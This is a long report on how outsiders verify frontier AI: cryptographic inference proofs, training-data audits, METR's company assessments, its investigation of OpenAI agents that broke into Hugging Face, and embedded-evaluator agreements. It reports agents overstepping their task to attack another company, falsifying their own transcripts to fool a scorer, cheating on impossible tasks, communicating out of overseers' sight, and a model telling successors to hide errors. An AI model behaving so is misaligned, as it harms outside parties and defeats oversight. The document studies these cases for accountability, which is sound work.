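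Commercial services have begun to use attestation for deployed models. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure publishes a policy for its confidential AI service that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. The policy covers more of the product than a hash of the weights does. Attestation is still hard to scale to the largest models, which need many processors at once. Trask and colleagues used one GPU and plan to extend the method to large clusters next.

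### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. Whoever checks the proof has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the company or a chip manufacturer.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to test scores with a toolkit called ezkl. The company converts the model into a long list of simple arithmetic steps. It then runs the model on the test questions and generates a proof for each answer, showing that a model whose weights have a particular hash gives that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. A customer who later doubts which model wrote a reply can challenge the company to produce a proof for that reply with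 the same hash.

A single proof for a toy language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes to generate and needed a 219-gigabyte file, and the company would need a new proof for every token. South and colleagues accepted that this ruled out using the method on frontier models.

Newer systems have changed this. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from the same month. The table gives their speeds alongside those of ezkl and zkLLM, an earlier system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed for comparison. The tests used different hardware and lengths of text, so the results are a better guide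 to the rate of progress than to how the systems rank.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run of the model | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 59 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | About 20 seconds | Yes |
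| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |

The FlashProve proving time comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method. FlashProve is faster per request when it handles many requests at once, reaching about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Before the first proof, it takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

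Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary software, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same text. That is too much to prove every customer's conversation, but it may be practical for an audit. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving all 1,000 attempts in the biological weapons example would cost about $64 and take one GPU 26 hours, if the model were the size of Qwen2.5 and each attempt fitted into 4,096 tokens.

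A developer could reduce the work further by committing to all its answers and proving only those that an assessor picks at random. With 59 proofs, the assessor would have the same 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 5% of its answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes checking only a sample of the calculations behind an answer. Committing to the calculations takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker because an error may be in a calculation that nobody checks.

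### What the proofs leave out

The two new systems, FlashProve and Sable, prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimals, and its results can vary with the hardware, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The two versions often produce different output. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test for FlashProve, none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choices at every token.

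A mismatch is therefore no sign of fraud. But it means a developer has to both test the whole-number version and serve it to customers. Otherwise, the assessor still has to determine whether the tested and served versions behave alike.

These methods have also been tested on far less text than an evaluation can involve. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg's longest test used 16,384, while the model in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise had up to 100 million tokens. FlashProve's main benchmark also proved only one new token per request, although it can check whole replies under a looser rule. Sable checks every token of a reply, but its proofs reveal information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model.

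The marking of the model's answers also needs checking. South and colleagues note that this is easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder when the model writes a program, because the developer must also prove what happened when the program ran. The proof does not cover a human expert's judgment of a biology answer.

In *AViD Workshop 2026*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI calls real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". This seems reasonable given the progress since 2024. FlashProve is still a research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its products.

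### Checking what a model learned from

An assessor may also want to know what the developer trained the model on, for example when the developer says that it removed all texts about dangerous viruses or never trained on the test questions. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give the assessor a record of the training, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The assessor would then check the record for signs that it is false.

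One test of a developer's training record relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it was just trained on, an advantage that fades as training continues. Each saved copy of the model should therefore do best on the data that the record lists immediately before it. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped that data or invented the copy. The assessor can also repeat a suspicious stretch of training and check whether the result matches.

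The method fixes the order of the data to stop a developer from inventing a convincing dataset afterwards. The developer shuffles the items using a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one item then changes the entire order, so the saved copies no longer match the record.

The main tests need only 1% of the data and add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, not counting any stretches of training that the assessor repeats. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2 and on public models with up to 1 billion parameters. When they secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch of training, the memory test did not detect it, but repeating that stretch did.

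The method can't reliably detect a modest amount of extra data added in a few places, so a developer could still hide a small set of dangerous documents. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on it. The assessor needs to see the data and the weights, which companies rarely allow, and needs hardware that can repeat part of the training. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal, without a mathematical guarantee.

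A newer system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), keeps the weights secret and handles models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took roughly half an hour, and the longest proof then took about 131 seconds. The system proves how well the committed weights score on chosen pieces of text, although the paper's title calls this a "proof of training". A high score may suggest that the model trained on similar material, but it doesn't show which documents the developer used or left out.

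### Genuine results from the wrong test

The company in the biological weapons example could pass nearly all of these checks. It could publish a hash of its model, run the 1,000 attempts inside an enclave, and prove that 40 succeeded and that customers get the same model. The 4% success rate would be genuine, but it would come from the narrow test and the lenient way of counting that the company chose.

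The proofs wouldn't reveal the earlier run with better tools either, because an enclave can attest to what ran inside it but has no record of what ran on the company's other computers. Ruling out hidden runs would require an AAL-4 audit, which isn't feasible yet.

Technical checks would also confirm as genuine the low score of a model that deliberately underperforms. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Someone still has to judge whether the questions, tools and threshold suit the danger, which requires knowledge of biology and how people misuse AI as well as cryptography.

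## Outside assessment of a whole company and of its incidents

Release tests miss most of a frontier developer's internal use of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). In 2026 METR tried two ways to examine that use. In the spring it assessed how four companies used AI internally, and in the summer it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company during a test.

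### From the model to the company

By early 2026, AI agents were doing a lot of engineering work inside AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws, agents could finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks. An agent usually needs access to a company's code and computers to do such work, and could misuse that access.

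METR thinks that assessing a company at regular intervals is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model when it is released. A periodic assessment covers whichever models are most capable on the chosen dates, whether or not the company ever releases them. Release tests have one advantage: they come just before a launch decision, so a bad result can delay the product. A periodic assessment isn't tied to a launch that could be delayed in this way.

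### How METR assessed four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR describes a process with these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI, and how fast it was making progress.
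3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. This was a notice, not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits after they commented.

The companies could withhold facts, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval.

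METR sorted its evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and it tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

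METR could test some of these claims itself. It used several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks to measure what agents could do. For other claims it depended more on the companies. METR thought monitoring was likely to work partly because the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems. That reasoning would be less informative if a company had trained it to look good to readers. METR ran experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be, but it also relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

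### Which way the weaknesses push the result

METR says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it gives several reasons.

Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any non-public information. METR delivered its private reports before that point, so a company could have read the findings about itself and then withdrawn. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, the public would have seen a report on four companies without knowing that two others had taken part, which could have made the industry look safer than it is. There is no sign that this happened, but the agreement would have hidden it.

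METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its key claims. METR had seen those details, so removing them didn't necessarily affect its conclusions, but readers have less evidence to check. Companies have more reason to remove embarrassing facts than reassuring ones, so the published evidence probably makes them look better than the full evidence would. This bias isn't certain, because companies may also remove reassuring trade secrets, such as the design of a good security system.

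METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That standard is reasonable if an assessor applies it equally to flattering claims, but METR mentions applying it only to unflattering ones. This again favours the companies, though probably only slightly, since the claims were marginal.

METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and says this influenced the design of the pilot and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This hides differences between them more than it changes the overall result. If three companies monitored their agents well and the fourth barely did, readers wouldn't know which one to worry about.

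METR also has a reason to find catastrophic risks, because it studies them and relies on donors who presumably care about them. But the weaknesses it declares mostly favour the companies. Because its process tended to soften bad news, its conclusion that agents couldn't sustain a small rogue deployment deserves more doubt than its conclusion that they could plausibly start one.

### An investigation with seven questions

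In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their engagement. Because OpenAI had announced the assessment publicly, it could not have dropped it as quietly as a company could have left METR's spring pilot.

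METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the bad behaviour.

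The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. This was useful to learn, but the agreement that let METR examine the faults of someone else's benchmark didn't let it examine the effectiveness of the safeguards around the agents.

### How the investigators found the missing transcripts

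OpenAI initially planned for the investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, to spend two days at its offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the evidence was.

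OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They learned that OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and they used the message board to check how many were missing. An agent must have written each message, so if no transcript shows an agent writing a particular message, a transcript is probably missing or incomplete.

They picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in their transcripts. This suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, but with such a small sample, the result is compatible with a true share of traceable messages anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

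OpenAI searched again and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming that its own evidence was badly incomplete and for inviting the investigators back a third time.

For that visit, in mid-August, the company provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple text search for the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and matched 99 of them to agents in the collection, so they could be fairly confident that the true share of messages with a match was at least 95%. For six of the 99, they couldn't find the action that produced the message, often because part of the transcript was missing. METR therefore estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the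 board.

This check depends on the message board record being complete, and OpenAI supplied that record too. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it, so the agents might have deleted messages. METR thinks this is unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### When the agents can alter the evidence

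The larger collection also showed that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, but a new search found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The agents apparently did this to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read the transcripts. METR found little sign that they were trying to fool people.

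All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. Subtler ones would be harder to spot, and METR can't rule them out. Undetected false entries are a different problem from a developer withholding evidence. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw nothing to contradict this, but OpenAI's statement couldn't cover changes it hadn't noticed.

### AI agents as investigators

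Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR estimates that the analysis would have cost about $400,000 if OpenAI had not provided its models for free. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost about the same.

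The agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones. METR thinks a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says an investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

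Some of the mistakes may have been systematic. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. METR worries that such summaries made the agents seem more honest than they were, and thinks the summaries may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

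About 5% of the agents in the attack were running Sol, so the model was partly investigating its own conduct. METR didn't catch Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict, though OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

METR's findings therefore vary in how well the evidence supports them:

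| Finding | Main evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | A copy of the board and nearly all the relevant transcripts | OpenAI supplied both records |
| About 700 joined the attack | Sol searched every transcript | Sol may have misclassified some agents |
| Most joined mainly to learn about the scorer | Sol analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour | METR had no time to check the analysis carefully |
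| At least 96 agents falsified transcript entries | Sol searched every transcript | Sol missed some known cases |
| No agent tried to alert a human | Sol searched every transcript and found only three to six agents that considered it | Sol may have missed some attempts |

The finding about motives needs the most caution, because METR itself says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The investigators report that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. Sol judged that about 60% of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts.

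### Comments and redactions

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR says that, apart from redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

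OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of these changes may have made the report more accurate, but readers can't judge them without seeing the drafts. METR says it knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this influenced how it drafted and redacted the report.

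That pressure favours the company, as in the Frontier Risk Report. It can't have softened the main facts much, because METR still reported that hundreds of agents had joined an attack they often recognised as outside their task. It could have had more effect on how serious the incident sounds.

The redactions may also have removed useful evidence about causes, because OpenAI cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. A person who spoke to Reuters about evaluators' past dealings with AI companies said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk.

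### What the investigators could not establish

That model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented experiments on why the model had behaved as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

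One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. The agreed scope did not cover whether this explanation was correct, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week. According to OpenAI's presentation at a security conference, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI gave reasons for both dates, including that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But a report on the attack can't show how the behaviour developed or how far it eventually went.

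The investigators were allowed to examine only a narrow set of events, but they obtained nearly all the evidence about those events. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", which is a fair description of its scope.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm what had happened. METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation, though a reader who saw the two reports together could easily assume that METR had checked them.

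OpenAI's report says the company missed several warning signs before the attack, including an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert falls within the dates METR examined, but OpenAI's response to it was not among the seven questions. OpenAI was candid in disclosing these failures, but METR had no mandate to look for others.

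## Evaluators working inside AI companies

METR's investigators first visited OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face was over, and the evidence they received was missing most of the relevant transcripts. An evaluator embedded in the company might have read those transcripts as the agents wrote them. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. By December, Anthropic had given a METR team close to the access an employee has, while OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements.

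### Why tests before release come too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model could also tamper with the training of its successor long before anyone outside the company tested it.

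Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs. They would examine copies of the model saved during training, records of what it did on its training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the company responded to warning signs.

Suppose a model learns during training to hide its failures on programming tasks. The company notices and penalises the hiding until its tests no longer detect any. An evaluator who receives only the finished model will see a model that appears honest, but an evaluator with the training records can find out when the hiding began, compare copies of the model from before and after the penalty, and investigate whether it stopped hiding its failures or just got better at hiding them.

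Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a check before a public launch isn't designed to cover internal tests.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, with embedded evaluators as a first step. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

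Neither phrase is very precise, since a billing engineer and a researcher who trains the next model are both employees but see very different things. The White House accord, which both companies signed later that month, also called for independent evaluation but did not explain how it should work.

OpenAI said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. It also said that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while companies should be able to protect sensitive information. These principles conflict when the evidence for a finding is sensitive.

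Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work was to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the choice, it had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report its findings.

In an open letter, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as their minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

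### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. According to one of these people, the two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

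Companies have reason to fear that an evaluator who sees two companies' training methods could harm either of them by accident. One safeguard is to have a colleague present when staff talk to the evaluator, but staff may then speak less freely. Another is to ban evaluators from working for two companies. This would be manageable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make a large share of the world's qualified evaluators unavailable to all but one company.

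Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

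Anthropic confirmed part of the story, saying it would have a veto over reports by new firms, presumably including Faculty. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text, but it may not need to if it can remove any confidential passage. The account of the talks comes from anonymous sources, and companies often open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already progressed by 8 October.

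### What Anthropic agreed with METR

A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

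Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of these categories, so the full list may be longer.

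The restriction on architecture could matter for safety as well as for trade secrets. METR has argued that monitoring works partly because models have to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems. If Anthropic designed a model that could do more of its reasoning without words, METR would need to know and might want to tell the public.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

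- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- Those in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Starting with a small project is sensible, but an evaluator that hopes for more access and freedom has a reason not to annoy the company.

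UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The access is similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank inspectors work for the government and the bank can't remove them.

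### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies AI behaviour and the quality of tests, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. The table combines OpenAI's announcement, which the commentator thezvi quotes at length, with details from the assessors and news reports.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
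|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Do models secretly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What do models' internals reveal during training? |
| **Team and duration** | Six people for four months | Not announced | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not announced |
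| **Access** | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| **Staff to interview** | OpenAI chooses, but Apollo can suggest names | Not announced | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Not announced |
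| **Publication** | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run and choose which searches and experiments to try. OpenAI also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would assess OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organizations had not settled the scope.

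Transluce's restriction on publishing applies to the models the public knows least about. Once OpenAI releases a model, many other people can test it. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss a serious problem in an internal model, it can tell OpenAI but not the public.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than assessment. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. This could make the models safer, but a firm that helps fix a model during training is partly helping to develop it, so it doesn't fit the usual definition of a third party.

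### The four claims that Apollo will test

Apollo's agreement is the best documented of the four. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation says it will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. It will assess four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to attempt subversion.
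2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model attempted subversion, the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about training may be the hardest for OpenAI to defend. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Apollo and OpenAI had also shown that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Whether these cases refute the claim will depend partly on what Apollo counts as subversion.

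One clear case of subversion during internal use would refute the claim that there has been none, but finding no cases is harder to interpret because Apollo will rely partly on OpenAI's monitoring and the models' written reasoning. If models can plan subversion without leaving detectable signs, finding no cases is weak evidence that none occurred. The value of the other results therefore depends partly on whether such planning is detectable, and Apollo would do well to state, with each result, how confident it is that it is.

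Apollo will receive relevant code, datasets and training run results, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also query copies of models from different points in training. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. In the biological weapons example, the company had left out an earlier run with better tools. An evaluator with Apollo's access could find such a run only if it involved an agreed model and took place in the agreed period.

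OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would endanger intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it could be unfavourable.

### What Apollo may publish

Apollo will write one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will explain its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

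OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule prevents the most blatant censorship, but it is hard to enforce in less obvious cases. A damaging fact about training will often reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models, which would give the company an acceptable reason to remove it. Apollo's best protection is its right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

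A stricter rule applies to facts that Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish them only if it can establish them independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation (a written statement that they are true).

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for the gap in the system's records and report what it finds there. If those records aren't available, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. But Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, so readers wouldn't learn what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

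There is a good case for requiring confirmation, because one employee can be mistaken and a signed statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has learned, which may reveal who said it.

The rules on interviews make this worse. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored probably won't want OpenAI to know about the conversation. Apollo can still find such problems in the records, but it may not know where to look.

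OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. That helps if Apollo already knows whom to ask for, but not if the person with the important information is afraid to come forward.

### What the evaluators had asked for

Before signing the agreement, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight in development decisions. Apollo proposed that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them and publish the results.

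A claim-based evaluation is useful because it answers a definite question. An evaluator reporting on whether anyone could detect a model's subversive reasoning, for example, has to explain how they checked. But developers may choose claims they know they can defend. The company in the biological weapons example could claim that its model succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts, and an embedded evaluator would have to agree. Apollo's four claims are more useful because they cover training, testing and internal use, and because at least one of them may be false.

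The pilot follows the claim-based design closely and gives Apollo a substantial team of six, about a third of its staff if it still has the 15 to 20 people that Brundage and colleagues reported in January. The agreement does less to address Apollo's concern about decisions. As reported, its terms cover access and publication but do not oblige OpenAI to delay a model or change its training after a bad finding. Transluce's planned follow-up will at least include information on how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model.

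On 14 October, METR asked for broader access, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff and let evaluators publish promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. Its alignment assessment proposal from the same month outlined a broad survey of misalignment to help identify the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

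| METR's request | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access comparable to an employee's | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams |
| Private interviews with staff | OpenAI selects the staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Openness about redactions | Apollo may explain their effect | METR may publicly dispute them |

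METR's agreement with OpenAI is much narrower than METR's proposal. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive", since the first phase covers only the company's largest training run. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. That analysis could be valuable, because California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The largest run is a reasonable place to start, but METR can't use it to find out how common such incidents are elsewhere in the company.

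### Does OpenAI's access match the pledge?

Many researchers think not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

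thezvi adds that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which the commentary considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

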